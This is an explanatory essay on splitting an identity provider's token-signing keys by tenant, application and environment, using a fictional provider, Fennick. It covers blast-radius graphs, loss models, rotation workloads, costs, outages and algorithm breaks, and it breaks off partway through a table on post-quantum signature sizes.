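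Production also has to keep the two bundles apart. Merging bundles from different domains would have the same effect as pooling the hospital's and the bank's keys, and SPIFFE's federation standard forbids it. A bundle doesn't contain the name of its domain, so software has to record the name when it fetches the bundle and keep the name with the bundle.

Taking a trust domain's name from the web address of its bundle is unsafe. In the standard's example, Alice keeps her bundle on the web host MyPage, at an address that begins with `mypage.example.com`. If Bob's software takes the trust domain's name from that address, it will treat Alice's keys as MyPage's, and Alice can then impersonate MyPage's programs to Bob. Administrators therefore have to enter the trust domain's name and the bundle's address separately, and protect both settings from tampering.

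Federation can also create a chain of dependencies, in which one domain publishes its bundle on a server in a second domain, whose own bundle comes from a third. An attacker who takes over a domain in the chain can supply false keys for the next one, so the standard generally discourages long chains. To end a federation, an administrator deletes the other domain's bundle, stops fetching it and makes sure every program has dropped its copy.

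### Derived keys in Amazon's request signing

Amazon's Signature Version 4 is a useful comparison because it creates a separate key for each day, region and service from one secret. A customer's program uses these keys to sign its requests to AWS, whereas an identity provider signs tokens for other systems to accept.

That secret is the customer's secret access key, which AWS also holds. The customer's software derives the narrower keys with HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message and produces a fixed-length result. AWS specifies four steps, shown here for a request to its storage service, S3, in Ireland on 5 December 2026:

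```
DateKey              = HMAC("AWS4" + secret access key, "20261205")
DateRegionKey        = HMAC(DateKey, "eu-west-1")
DateRegionServiceKey = HMAC(DateRegionKey, "s3")
SigningKey           = HMAC(DateRegionServiceKey, "aws4_request")
```

The result of each step is the key for the next. The software uses the last key to compute one more HMAC over the time, the region, the service and a digest of the request. AWS repeats the calculation and accepts the request only if the signatures match.

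Someone who steals the `DateRegionKey` for Ireland can calculate the keys for every service there, because the remaining steps use only that key and public names. To calculate the key for any other region, the thief would need the `DateKey`. The thief knows the message, `eu-west-1`, and the result, but must find the `DateKey` that connects them. Brandwine, an Amazon security engineer, explained in the 2022 talk *A day in the life of a billion requests* that nobody had found a faster way to do this than guessing. The `DateKey` is 256 bits long, so there are too many possibilities to try.

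| Stolen key | Requests the thief can sign | How long the key works |
|---|---|---|
| secret access key | any region, any service | until someone cancels it |
| `DateKey` | any region, any service | one day |
| `DateRegionKey` | one region, any service | one day |
| `SigningKey` | one region, one service | one day |

In every row, the thief can act only as one user and only where that user has permission. The top row applies only within a single group of AWS regions, because credentials don't work across groups.

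Amazon derived keys partly to keep its services running. Until about the end of 2011, S3 and every other service had to send each request to a central checking service, and if that service failed, the whole region failed with it. Brandwine explains that Amazon refused to give S3 the customer's secret because S3 could then have signed requests to other services. Under Version 4, the checking service can give S3 the day's `SigningKey`, which S3 keeps for a few minutes and uses to check later requests itself. An attacker who broke into S3 and copied its stored keys couldn't use them to sign requests to any other service.

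Amazon later used derived keys to separate regions. Customers had to turn on its Hong Kong region, which opened in 2019, before using it. For customers who do, Amazon sends the region a `DateRegionKey` instead of the secret access key, so someone who steals that key in Hong Kong can't use it anywhere else. According to Brandwine, older regions such as Ireland receive the secret itself, so a thief who copied it from the checking service there could sign requests for other regions.

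The narrow keys limit how requests can be routed. InfoQ's *Removing a Hidden Round Trip from a Multi-Region AWS API* points out that a program must choose a region before it signs a request, so the network can't redirect the request to another region afterwards. Amazon also offers Version 4A, a variant whose signatures can be valid in several regions. According to AWS, this variant signs every request with the same private key, whatever the date, region or service. A thief who steals that key from the customer can therefore sign requests for any of them. But AWS needs only the public key to check the signatures, and that key can't be used to sign requests.

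Fennick couldn't sign its tokens with Version 4's keys without a similar compromise, because HMAC keys are shared secrets and its applications could use them to forge tokens. Fennick could derive a separate key pair for each environment from one master secret, but anyone who stole the master could derive every key. It would need to keep the master out of every environment, or simply generate each key pair independently.

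### Read-only domain controllers

In a Windows network, a well-guarded site can accept a key from a poorly guarded one, but only for certain people. Suppose Marsh Hospital opens a small clinic whose only server stands in an unlocked cupboard. The clinic's staff need to log in even when the connection to the hospital is down, so the server has to issue Kerberos tickets. But if it held the hospital's central ticket key, a burglar could use the key to forge tickets for anyone in the hospital.

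Microsoft's solution is the read-only domain controller, a login server for branch offices. The hospital gives it an allowed list of accounts that it may handle and a denied list of accounts that it may not. It also has its own ticket-signing key, and Microsoft's *Notes on Kerberos kvno in Windows RODC environment* explains that each ticket carries a number identifying the controller whose key protects it. A nurse at the clinic can then open a folder at the main hospital:

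1. The clinic's controller checks the nurse's password and issues a ticket-granting ticket with its own key.
2. The nurse's computer sends this ticket to a main controller at the hospital and asks for access to the file server.
3. The main controller uses the number to find the clinic's key, then checks that the nurse is on the clinic's allowed list and not on its denied list.
4. It looks up the nurse's permissions in its own records and issues a ticket for the file server.

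A thief who has the clinic's key can forge the ticket in step 1. If the ticket names the hospital's finance director, who isn't on the allowed list, the main controller rejects it in step 3. If the ticket names the nurse but adds an administrator's permissions, the main controller discards those permissions in step 4. The thief can therefore act only as people on the clinic's list, with their ordinary permissions. An attacker who takes over the clinic's server can also copy the stored credentials of people on the list, so replacing the ticket key isn't enough to recover.

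*At the Edge of Tier Zero* (Shamir, 2023) describes how this boundary can fail. If the allowed list includes an administrator of the whole network, a thief with the clinic's key can take over the network. The denied list overrides the allowed list and by default contains the most powerful groups. Microsoft's *Review the removal of the default members from the Denied RODC Password* recommends leaving them there.

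The boundary also fails if an attacker controls the clinic controller's entry in the hospital's central directory. That entry holds both lists, so the attacker can add an administrator to the allowed list and remove them from the denied list. Shamir therefore recommends protecting the entry as strictly as the main controllers, even though the server can be kept somewhere less secure.

Shamir says organisations often get this wrong when they set up the server. Local technicians prepare it and keep control of its directory entry after the central team has turned it into a controller. In another common arrangement, the allowed list is a group containing everyone at the site, and the local technicians decide who belongs to it. If the central team maintains the denied list properly, the technicians can't use the group to gain an administrator's access, but they could still add the finance director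 unless that account is on the denied list too.

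## How far partitioning reduces the damage from a theft

A stolen key's blast radius includes the systems that accept the key and the systems a thief can reach through them. Fennick has to count both to compare ways of splitting its keys.

### Tracing everything a stolen key can reach

Fennick can work this out with a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is one tenant's use of an application in one environment, such as the bank's Files in the commercial environment, and Fennick has 21 of them. The arrows from a point show where someone can go next after logging in there as any user they like. Suppose Fennick's graph has these arrows:

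- from Assistant to Files, for the same tenant and environment, because Assistant can exchange its users' tokens
- from Console to the same tenant's other applications in that environment, because an administrator can create an account with a known password
- from the staff's Console to every customer's Files in that environment, because support engineers can open customers' documents there

To find a key's blast radius, Fennick marks every point that accepts the key, then follows the arrows from point to point until it finds no new ones. Suppose Fennick has split its keys by tenant, application and environment together, and a thief steals the key for the staff's commercial Console.

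1. Only the staff's commercial Console accepts the key.
2. Its arrows lead to the staff's Assistant, Files and weight store, and to the hospital's Files and the bank's Files.
3. The only arrow from those points runs from the staff's Assistant to the staff's Files, which Fennick has already marked.

The thief can reach six of the 21 points. The table gives the same calculation for each way of splitting the keys.

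| How Fennick splits its keys | Keys | Points that accept a key, on average | Points a thief can reach, on average | Points a thief can reach with the worst key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one shared global key | 1 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| by tenant | 4 | 5.3 | 6 | 15 (staff) |
| by application | 4 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 21 (Console) |
| by environment | 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 (commercial) |
| by all three | 21 | 1 | 2.1 | 6 (the staff's commercial Console) |

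Splitting keys by application reduces the damage less than splitting them by tenant once Fennick follows the arrows from Console, though the two look equally good before that. Splitting by environment needs only three keys and keeps more of its benefit, because no arrow crosses from one environment to another.

Adding one arrow can make a stolen key much more damaging. Suppose Fennick has all 21 keys, but its engineers, tired of logging in twice, let the commercial Console accept staff logins from the test system. A thief with the test Console key can then reach ten points instead of four, including the commercial weight store and both commercial customers' documents. The average across all keys rises only from 2.1 to 2.4, so Fennick should check the worst keys as well as the average.

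A large provider has far too many attack paths to trace by hand. Microsoft's July 2026 progress report, *Securing our future*, advises organisations to examine how identities, code, settings and networks interact, and to fix combined attack paths before isolated flaws. Microsoft built a system of AI agents to find such paths in its own cloud services, and its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, though that figure doesn't show how many paths the agents missed.

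### More keys and smaller losses

Counting points treats the test system's made-up data as equal to the bank's documents. A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, can put a value on the data instead.

Suppose a provider holds data worth V in total and divides it into m equal partitions, each with its own key. Each key has the same chance p of being stolen in a year, the thefts are independent, and a thief with one key gets only that key's partition.

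```
loss from one theft             V / m
expected loss in a year         m x p x (V / m) = pV
chance of at least one theft    1 - (1 - p)^m
```

The table assumes that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, so the expected loss is the same however many partitions there are. With 100 keys instead of one, each theft does a hundredth of the damage, but thefts are 100 times as frequent.

| Keys | Loss from one theft | Expected loss in a year | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance of losing more than a tenth of V in a year |
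|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of V | 1% of V | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% of V | 1% of V | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1% of V | 1% of V | 63% | less than one in 100 million |

Partitioning doesn't change a customer's own risk in this model. The hospital has a 1% chance of losing its data each year, whether it shares a key or has its own. But with separate keys, the provider has almost no chance of all its customers losing their data in the same year. This is valuable if harm grows faster than the size of the loss. Fennick might survive the theft of one customer's documents but go bankrupt after the theft of everyone's.

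Some of the work after a theft is much the same whether the theft is small or large. Fennick has to investigate each theft, replace the key and tell the customers affected. It would expect to do this once a century with one key and once a year with 100 keys.

Partitioning can also raise the expected loss. A provider that can't afford hardware protection for 100 keys might move them into ordinary software, and if that doubles each key's chance of theft, the expected loss doubles too. Partitions also have to divide the data rather than copy it. If ten partitions each hold the same customer list, a thief needs only one of the ten keys to get it, and the chance of losing the list rises from 1% to 9.6%.

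### Thefts that expose every key

The model's least realistic assumption is that thefts are independent. An attacker who breaks into the server that holds all 100 keys can take them together, which can remove the benefit of using separate keys.

Let c be the chance that a theft exposes every key. Otherwise it exposes only one. The expected share of the data lost in a theft is then:

```
c + (1 - c) / m
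```

| Keys | Share lost per theft if c = 5% | Share lost per theft if c = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 5.95% | 1.99% |
| 1,000 | 5.10% | 1.10% |
| 10,000 | 5.01% | 1.01% |

If c is 5%, going from 100 keys to 10,000 reduces the expected share by less than one percentage point. Keeping 100 keys and lowering c to 1% reduces it by almost four points. With 20 or more keys, the 5% chance of losing everything already accounts for more than half of the expected loss, so the provider should start separating the places where it keeps its keys before it creates many more keys.

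The separation doesn't have to be complete. Suppose a provider spreads 100 keys evenly over ten signing systems that have nothing in common. If 5% of thefts expose every key in one system and the rest expose a single key, the expected share lost is 5%/10 + 95%/100 = 1.45%, less than a third of the about 5% expected with 10,000 keys in a single system.

The 5% is a guess. Providers have little evidence for a better figure, since even the theft of Microsoft's consumer key remains unexplained.

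### What partitions usually share

Separate keys often depend on the same people, machines and software. The table lists common examples.

| What the partitions share | How one failure can expose them all | How to split it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing service | an attacker who takes over the software can request signatures with any key | run a separate service for each group of partitions, with access only to that group's keys |
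| Credentials for the hardware security module | one stolen credential works for every key in the module | give each service its own credential, or its own module |
| Administrators | an attacker with one administrator's account can change who may use any key | appoint different administrators for each group, and require two people for each change |
| Backups | one backup, or the key that encrypts it, gives access to every signing key | encrypt each group's backups with a different key and store them separately |
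| Deployment pipeline, which installs new software | one malicious update reaches every signing service | use separate approvals, and update one group at a time |
| Code | one bug leaks or weakens every key | test keys with independent tools, and consider different software for the most sensitive group |

A provider may split several parts of its signing system and still leave them exposed to a common failure. If Fennick runs three signing services but one administrator can log in to all of them, an attacker with that administrator's password can use the keys in all three. Updating one service at a time limits the damage from a malicious update only if someone notices it before it reaches the next service.

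Code is the hardest of these to split, because providers have good reasons to use the same well-tested software everywhere. *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (Ryan, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can calculate the private key. Ryan and Hanno Böck searched for public keys with suspicious runs of zeros. They quickly factored hundreds of them, recovering 603 different private keys, and traced many to a programming mistake in old versions of CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program.

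CompleteFTP doesn't sign login tokens, but an identity provider's key generator could have a similar bug. An attacker could then calculate every private key from the published key sets, even if the provider stored each one in a different building.

### Keeping key stores apart

Microsoft has tried to isolate its signing systems from the rest of its network. According to Microsoft's *Secure Identities*, engineers still created keys by hand in 2016, when the company made the consumer key that Storm-0558 later used. An engineer generated a key pair from a secure workstation and copied the private key into encrypted storage. Copying a key by hand gives someone a chance to put it in the wrong place.

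Microsoft planned to automate all of this and turn its key-management systems into an "inner ring", cut off from its other production systems. Nobody would have access to the keys, only signed code could carry out key operations, and the systems would make no backups or automatic crash dumps. This was meant to keep the keys inside the ring even if an attacker took over all the systems around it.

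Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by September 2024 the company had moved the access-token signing keys for both Entra ID and personal accounts into hardware security modules. TechTarget quotes Microsoft as saying the change covered its public and US government clouds. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* adds that about 95% of the virtual machines that sign Entra ID tokens now use confidential computing, which hides a program's memory from the machine it runs on.

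These measures make it harder to steal any key, so they lower p in the model, but they don't necessarily lower c. If all of a provider's keys sit inside one inner ring, an attacker who breaches that ring may be able to request signatures with every key. Microsoft says it restricts key use to "isolated, dedicated key vault environments", but doesn't say whether each partition has its own vault, administrators and signing service.

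A password that works in two environments could also open two key stores. In July 2026, Microsoft reported 98.7% isolation of credentials across boundaries.

In the draft NIST guidance, Galluzzo and Regenscheid pay more attention to copies. They note that a provider may copy a key to several servers to share the load, or back it up to recover from a failure. They recommend never exporting a private key unencrypted, and involving at least two people whenever staff handle keys manually. The provider should encrypt backups with a key that stays in tamper-evident hardware, and must keep a list of the people and systems that may receive them. When it retires a signing key, it must destroy every copy, including those in backups and archives.

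A provider could partition its signing keys by tenant, audience and environment and still encrypt every partition's backups with the same key. Anyone who could use that key and read the backups would then have all the signing keys.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid consider confidential computing faster or cheaper than dedicated hardware, but say it has a larger attack surface. A provider could therefore use it for most partitions and reserve separate hardware modules for the few whose keys would do the most damage if stolen. Using both would also prevent a flaw in one technology from exposing every partition.

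### When the algorithm fails

Fennick signs all its tokens with RS256, which uses RSA. Anyone who found a practical way to factor RSA keys of the size Fennick uses could download its key sets and calculate all 21 signing keys. Separate vaults and administrators wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker wouldn't need to break into anything. Replacing the keys would help only if the new ones used a different algorithm or were large enough to resist the attack.

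In November 2026, Google DeepMind published research on factoring older, 1,024-bit RSA keys in bulk. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, explains that the method does some of the work once and reuses it for every key. The preparation costs about as much as breaking one key, after which each key costs about a thirtieth of the usual amount. If Fennick had 21 keys of this size, the cost of breaking them all, measured in the cost of breaking one, would be:

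```
one at a time:    21 x 1          = 21
in bulk:          1 + (21 / 30)   = 1.7
```

Factoring 100 keys in bulk would take about 4.3 times the work of factoring one key, instead of 100 times. Partitioning normally forces an attacker who factors keys to repeat the work for each partition, but bulk factoring avoids most of that repetition.

The result does not put current token-signing keys at risk. RS256 requires keys of at least 2,048 bits, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of that size and above remain secure. Nobody has yet implemented the bulk method, and the thirtyfold saving is a mathematical estimate. Antipov cites an estimate that directly factoring even a single 1,024-bit key would take one processor core between 500,000 and a million years.

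DeepMind also worked on an attack that forges RSA signatures without finding the key. The attacker first sends about four billion requests to the signing service, and can choose afterwards what to forge. Two AI agents repeated another group's experiment on a 1,024-bit key and cut the computation for one forgery from 1,380 core-years to 391. They finished in 3.2 days, using up to 300,000 cores and a software simulation of the signing device.

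This attack is relevant to shared signing services because an attacker who could send billions of requests might prepare forgeries for several keys. But the attacker must control the data that goes into the signature, and the attack doesn't work in the form described if the signing device computes the hash itself. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) says that the technique is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. The lower estimates are a reason to plan a replacement, but they don't mean the larger keys can be broken in practice.

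A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) on 5 December may turn out to matter more. The companies reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They don't name the algorithms or publish their methods, so identity providers can't tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect RSA or any other method they use to sign tokens. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, also takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

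Fennick could limit the damage from a future break in a signing algorithm by using different algorithms in different partitions. If it used RSA in half its partitions and a post-quantum method in the rest, a break in RSA would expose only the RSA half. But Fennick would then depend on two algorithms, and if both were equally likely to fail, the expected loss would stay the same, just as it does when a provider adds keys. Relying parties would also have to accept only the algorithm assigned to each partition, because if Files accepted either algorithm for the bank, a forger could use the broken one.

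Moving every partition to a stronger algorithm would lower the expected loss, but the new signatures are larger. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Microsoft has set a goal of 2029 for its critical products and services. NIST is updating its general advice, and the draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) adds the post-quantum algorithms.

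In this transition, identity providers have the advantage that an attacker who breaks a signing key can't use it to log in once relying parties have stopped accepting it. With encryption, an attacker can record messages today and read them years later, when a way to break the encryption exists.

### When partitioning lowers the expected loss

Partitioning lowers the expected loss when it moves valuable data away from badly guarded keys. The earlier example gave a yearly chance of theft of 5% in Fennick's test system, 1% in the commercial environment and 0.1% in the government cloud. Suppose the commercial data is worth 60, the government data 40 and the test data nothing:

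```
one key, kept in all three places:   6.0% x 100                           = 6.0 a year
a separate key for each:             (1% x 60) + (0.1% x 40) + (5% x 0)   = 0.64 a year
```

The expected loss falls by about nine-tenths with only three keys. The test key is still the easiest to steal, but it no longer gives access to anything valuable. Dividing the commercial customers into smaller groups would reduce the damage from each theft, but it wouldn't lower the expected loss further if all their keys had the same protection.

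Partitioning can also make a theft not worth the effort. Suppose an attacker would have to spend $2 million to steal a key, and all the provider's data together is worth $50 million to the attacker. The attacker's expected gain, before that cost, depends on how often a theft exposes every key:

| Keys | Expected gain if c = 5% | Expected gain if c = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $50 million |
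| 100 | $3.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 10,000 | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

If the attacker has a 5% chance of getting everything (c = 5%), the theft remains profitable however many keys the provider adds. With better separation, 100 keys are enough to make it unprofitable.

This deterrent works best against criminals who want as much data as possible and don't care whose it is. They can still go after a single bank's key if that bank's data alone is worth $10 million to them. A government that wants a particular official's email may spend far more to get it than the email would sell for. Storm-0558 chose its targets selectively, which fits this pattern. The deterrent also doesn't work on someone who finds a key by accident, in a backup or on a developer's laptop, because they spent nothing to get it.

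A provider may also respond sooner to a suspected theft if fewer customers depend on the key. Withdrawing a global key logs everyone out, which tempts the provider to wait for proof while the thief keeps reading data. If the hospital has its own key, a false alarm means that only the hospital's staff have to log in again.

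## What many keys cost an identity provider to run

A provider that gives each customer its own key can withdraw one without much disruption, but it has to create, record, publish, replace and destroy thousands of them. Suppose Fennick has grown to 10,000 commercial customers, each with 200 users and its own issuer and signing key. Software can do nearly all of the extra work inside Fennick's own systems. People who install keys by hand in other companies' applications do most of the rest.

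### Creating, recording and storing keys

Fennick needs a new key whenever a customer joins. Two engineers can create one shared key by hand, each checking the other's work, but they can't do that 10,000 times, so the sign-up software has to create each customer's key, issuer and key set along with the account. AWS's key-management service, which holds keys and signs on request, can create up to five keys a second by default, so Fennick could create all 10,000 in about 33 minutes. Those keys would use a tenth of the 100,000 that AWS allows by default in one account and region.

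Each key also needs an inventory entry that lists its customer, issuer, algorithm and replacement date, and the systems that may use it. If one of 10,000 keys has no entry, nobody is likely to notice, and Fennick may never replace or destroy it. Software can write the entry when it creates the key. It can also compare the inventory with the key store and the published key sets every night, and report any key that should no longer be there. This comparison could have caught the consumer key that Microsoft had stopped using by 2023 but still published. Microsoft now labels certificates with their tenant and cloud, which helps it find credentials that could cross a boundary.

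Storing keys is cheap for a business customer. AWS charges $1 a month for each key, and in its pricing example, 10,000 signatures with an elliptic-curve key cost $0.15. The web-hosting company Vercel charges nothing for keys or issuers. Its price for 10,000 signatures is $0.03 with RS256 and $0.15 with most other methods. The table is based on 5 billion tokens a year, assuming each of Fennick's 2 million users needs ten tokens on each of 250 working days.

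| Yearly cost | One shared key | 10,000 separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, storage | $12 | $120,000 |
| AWS, elliptic-curve signatures | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Vercel, storage | nothing | nothing |
| Vercel, RS256 signatures | $15,000 | $15,000 |

At AWS, separate keys cost $12 a year per customer. A hospital or bank pays its provider far more than that, but a free account may bring in nothing. By April 2025, Microsoft had removed 6.3 million tenants while clearing out old and unused resources. At AWS's price, keys for that many tenants would cost about $76 million a year. Microsoft runs its own hardware and wouldn't pay this, but any provider with many idle tenants could save money by creating each tenant's key only when someone first logs in.

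Fennick could also avoid the monthly charge by storing the keys itself. AWS can generate a key pair and return the private key encrypted, and charges only for the request. Fennick would keep 10,000 encrypted signing keys in a database and pay for a single AWS key that decrypts them. But this would make a common-cause compromise more likely, because the signing servers would hold decrypted keys in memory, where an attacker could copy them.

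Separate hardware costs much more than separate keys. AWS's pricing example uses two dedicated hardware security modules at $1.60 an hour each, or about $28,000 a year for the pair. If Fennick divided its customers into ten groups and gave each group its own pair, it would pay about $280,000 a year, compared with about $280 million a year for a pair for every customer.

### Publishing keys and choosing the right one

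Fennick has to keep 10,000 key sets online instead of one. Software can build each key set file from the inventory, then download it as an outsider would and use it to check a test token. Traffic also grows, though ordinary web caching can handle it. If 1,000 outside applications each serve all of Fennick's customers and fetch every key set once a day, Fennick answers 10 million requests a day, or about 116 a second, compared with 1,000 a day for one shared key set.

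Issuer names can reveal who Fennick's customers are. Anyone who guesses `https://login.fennick.example/oriel-bank` and finds a key set there learns that the bank uses Fennick. Using a random identifier instead of the name prevents this but makes the settings harder to read.

An identity provider with 10,000 keys, unlike one with a single key, must look up the customer's current key for every token it signs. AWS lets Fennick give each key an alias, a name that Fennick can later point at a different key. The signing software could then always request `marsh-hospital` and get the current key.

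This shortcut can fail because the signature covers the token's header, so the software has to write the key's identifier there before signing. If it writes `marsh-01` and Fennick then points the alias at `marsh-02` before the token is signed, Files will check the signature against `marsh-01` and turn the nurse away. To prevent this, the software has to look up which key the alias points to, write that key's identifier in the header, and ask for that exact key to sign the token. If it picks the wrong customer's key, relying parties that check properly will reject the token, so the nurse can't log in but no data leaks.

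More keys don't let Fennick sign tokens faster. By default, AWS allows 1,000 RSA operations a second, shared by all the keys in an account and region. Fennick's 20 million tokens a day average about 700 a second over eight hours, so a busy Monday morning could exceed the limit. Fennick could ask AWS to raise it or spread its customers over several accounts, each with its own limit. If each account had different administrators, this would also separate the key stores.

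### Replacing 40,000 keys a year

The number of routine replacements, also called rotations, grows fastest. Under the periods in NIST's draft, Fennick would have to make this many:

```
one shared key, every 30 days:      365 / 30      = about 12 a year
10,000 keys, every three months:    10,000 x 4    = 40,000 a year
                                    40,000 / 365  = about 110 a day
```

The final text sets the same period for shared and separate keys. Under the one-year limit, Fennick would replace a shared key once a year, while separate keys would require 10,000 replacements a year, or about 27 a day.

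Each replacement takes five steps:

1. Create the new key and add its verification key to the customer's key set.
2. Wait 24 hours, so that relying parties have time to fetch the new key set.
3. Start signing with the new key.
4. Wait an hour, until the last token signed with the old key has expired, and remove the old verification key.
5. Destroy the old signing key.

At 110 replacements a day, about 114 customers are in this 25-hour process at any time. If an engineer spent 20 minutes on each replacement, the work would take 13,000 hours a year, enough to occupy about seven full-time engineers, compared with four hours a year for the shared key.

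Identity software can do all five steps. Duende Software's *Automatic Token Signing Key Management* advertises automatic generation, replacement, distribution and retirement of keys in the company's login server. Keycloak's developers were still working on this in early 2026. Łaskawiec pointed out on their mailing list that a company can already automate replacement by having another program send Keycloak the necessary commands. Łaskawiec then found that someone had already submitted code to build the feature in. Alexander Schwartz, a Keycloak maintainer, commented on that code on 15 February, and Łaskawiec planned to review it that week.

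Automation also makes mistakes, but with more keys, each mistake affects fewer customers. Suppose one replacement in 1,000 fails and locks out everyone who depends on the key. With the shared key, a failure would happen about once in 80 years and lock out all 10,000 customers. With separate keys, failures would happen 40 times a year and lock out one customer each time. Fennick's support staff would be busier, but total customer lockouts would be about two-thirds lower over time because, under the draft, Fennick can replace each separate key less often. If both kinds of key lasted 90 days, the totals would be the same.

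### An outage from a missing key

On 15 March 2021, Microsoft's automation removed a signing key that was still in use, and people around the world couldn't log in to Teams, Office, Xbox Live and other services. Microsoft's preliminary explanation, reported by Turscak (2021) in *Notification*, was that engineers had marked the key to be kept longer than usual for a complex migration between clouds, but the system that deletes old keys on a schedule ignored the mark because of a bug.

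Microsoft's published key information changed at about 19:00 UTC. The new version lacked a key, and applications that fetched it stopped accepting tokens signed with that key. Microsoft restored the old version at 21:05, but each application recovered only when it fetched the information again. Some storage services kept the wrong version until Microsoft forced them to refresh, and the last of them recovered at 09:25 the next day, about twelve hours after the correction.

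Microsoft was building a backup login system at the time, but it didn't help because the failure was in checking tokens, and the backup could only issue them. After an outage in September 2020, Microsoft had also begun adding safeguards for changes to its login service. The safeguards for adding a key were ready, but those for removing one weren't due until mid-2021.

This may not be the 2021 outage that led Microsoft to stop replacing its consumer keys, since the Cyber Safety Review Board says a manual key replacement caused that one.

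The same bug would probably have done less harm if each organisation had its own key. The system would have reached the marked keys one at a time as they came up for deletion, and complaints from the first locked-out organisation could have led Microsoft to stop it. This depends on spreading replacements over time, because a provider that replaces all its customers' keys in one night can still lock everyone out at once.

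### Certificates that people install by hand

Fennick can't finish a replacement by itself when a SAML application needs someone to install the new certificate by hand. If that person is late, logins fail when Fennick starts signing with the new key or, in applications that check expiry dates, when the old certificate expires. An application that accepts two certificates at once avoids the problem, because an administrator can install the new one early and delete the old one later.

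Suppose each of Fennick's customers logs in to 20 SAML applications from other companies, and each application has its own certificate that lasts three years:

| How long a certificate lasts | Replacements a year for one customer | Replacements a year for all 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| three years | 7 | 67,000 |
| 90 days | 81 | 811,000 |

If each installation takes half an hour, customers would spend about 33,000 hours a year installing the three-year certificates. With 90-day certificates, a hospital administrator would have to install one every four or five days. Fennick can automate reminders, but administrators can avoid installing certificates by hand only if the application can fetch a SAML metadata document, which lists the current certificates. Sharing one certificate among all 20 applications wouldn't save much work, because an administrator would still have to install each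 new certificate in every application.

People tend to get around security rules they find slow and tedious. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) draws this lesson from the company's own engineering teams and concludes that a security standard should also make developers' work easier. Fennick could reduce the temptation to pool keys by supplying a library that stores each issuer's keys separately and refreshes them automatically.

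### Revoking a key in an emergency

Fennick recovers some of this effort when it suspects someone has stolen a key. The table compares withdrawing the shared key with withdrawing the hospital's key. It assumes that each user needs new tokens for three applications, that AWS's default limit of 1,000 signatures a second applies, and that the withdrawn key also signs SAML assertions for the customer's 20 outside applications.

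| | Shared key | Hospital's key |
|---|---|---|
| users who have to log in again | 2 million | 200 |
| time to sign their new tokens | 1 hour 40 minutes | less than a second |
| SAML applications that need a new certificate | 200,000 | 20 |

The last row is the most serious for a provider that signs SAML assertions with a shared key. The provider could replace the key in minutes, but its customers' administrators would need days or weeks to install 200,000 certificates. Until they finished, the provider would have to either keep signing with a key that a thief may hold or leave people locked out of applications that lacked the new certificate.

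Microsoft accidentally withdrew a shared key in March 2021, and the resulting outage gives an idea of what withdrawing one deliberately is like. Microsoft ended the outage by restoring the key, which a provider can't do if its key has been stolen. Until an application replaces its stored copy of the old key set, it rejects genuine tokens signed with the new key and still accepts forged ones signed with the old key.

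Applications in heavy use often stop accepting a withdrawn key quickly. Many token libraries fetch the key set again when they see an unfamiliar key identifier, so the first genuine token signed with the new key also makes the application drop the old one. With separate keys, this refresh happens separately for each customer. If Fennick withdraws a small firm's key on Friday evening and nobody there logs in until Monday, an application that refreshes once a day could accept forged tokens for that firm until Saturday evening. Fennick can prevent this in its own applications by signalling them to refresh immediately.

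If a thief has the signing key, Fennick has to revoke the key itself, because the thief can forge another token as soon as Fennick revokes one. Schwartz noted that Keycloak can end a session or revoke a single token, but thought that keeping a full history of tokens would take a lot of storage.

Separate keys take longer to replace if an attacker may have copied all of them. Fennick would have to create 10,000 new keys, which takes 33 minutes at AWS's default rate, and point 10,000 aliases at them, which takes another 33 minutes unless the two steps run at the same time. That delay is short compared with the day some relying parties need to fetch the new key sets. Fennick should still rehearse the replacement, because software that normally replaces 110 keys a day may fail when it has to replace 10,000 in an hour.

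Separate keys don't necessarily reduce the total number of people logged out over the years, but ordinary staff can handle many small interruptions more easily than one that affects everybody.

### Destroying old keys

Fennick can destroy a signing key as soon as the new one takes over. Relying parties need only the verification key to check tokens still in circulation, and Fennick can keep a copy of that key indefinitely to investigate old logins. Fennick retires 40,000 keys a year, so if it fails to destroy one in 10,000, a thief could still find four signing keys from each year. The nightly comparison therefore has to cover retired keys too.

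Keys should be deleted only after a delay, in case the deletion was a mistake. AWS sets a waiting period during which the owner can cancel the deletion, and it doesn't charge for the key during that time. Deleting an issuer takes effect sooner. Vercel warns that a deleted issuer no longer publishes a key set, so relying parties can't verify the tokens it signed. Fennick's software should therefore confirm that a customer has left before it deletes their issuer.

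### Larger keys and signatures

Post-quantum signatures will make tokens several times longer, however many keys a provider has. NIST's main standard for them, FIPS 204, defines a method called ML-DSA in three strengths. The table compares it with the two methods identity providers use most, using the nurse's token from the first example. The token's header and claims take up about 320 characters, and the signature makes up the rest.

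| Method | Verification key | Signature | The nurse's token | 10,000 verification keys, written as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES256 (elliptic curve) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 410 characters | 0.9 MB |
| RS256 (2,048-bit RSA) | 259 bytes | 256 bytes | 670 characters | 3.5 MB |
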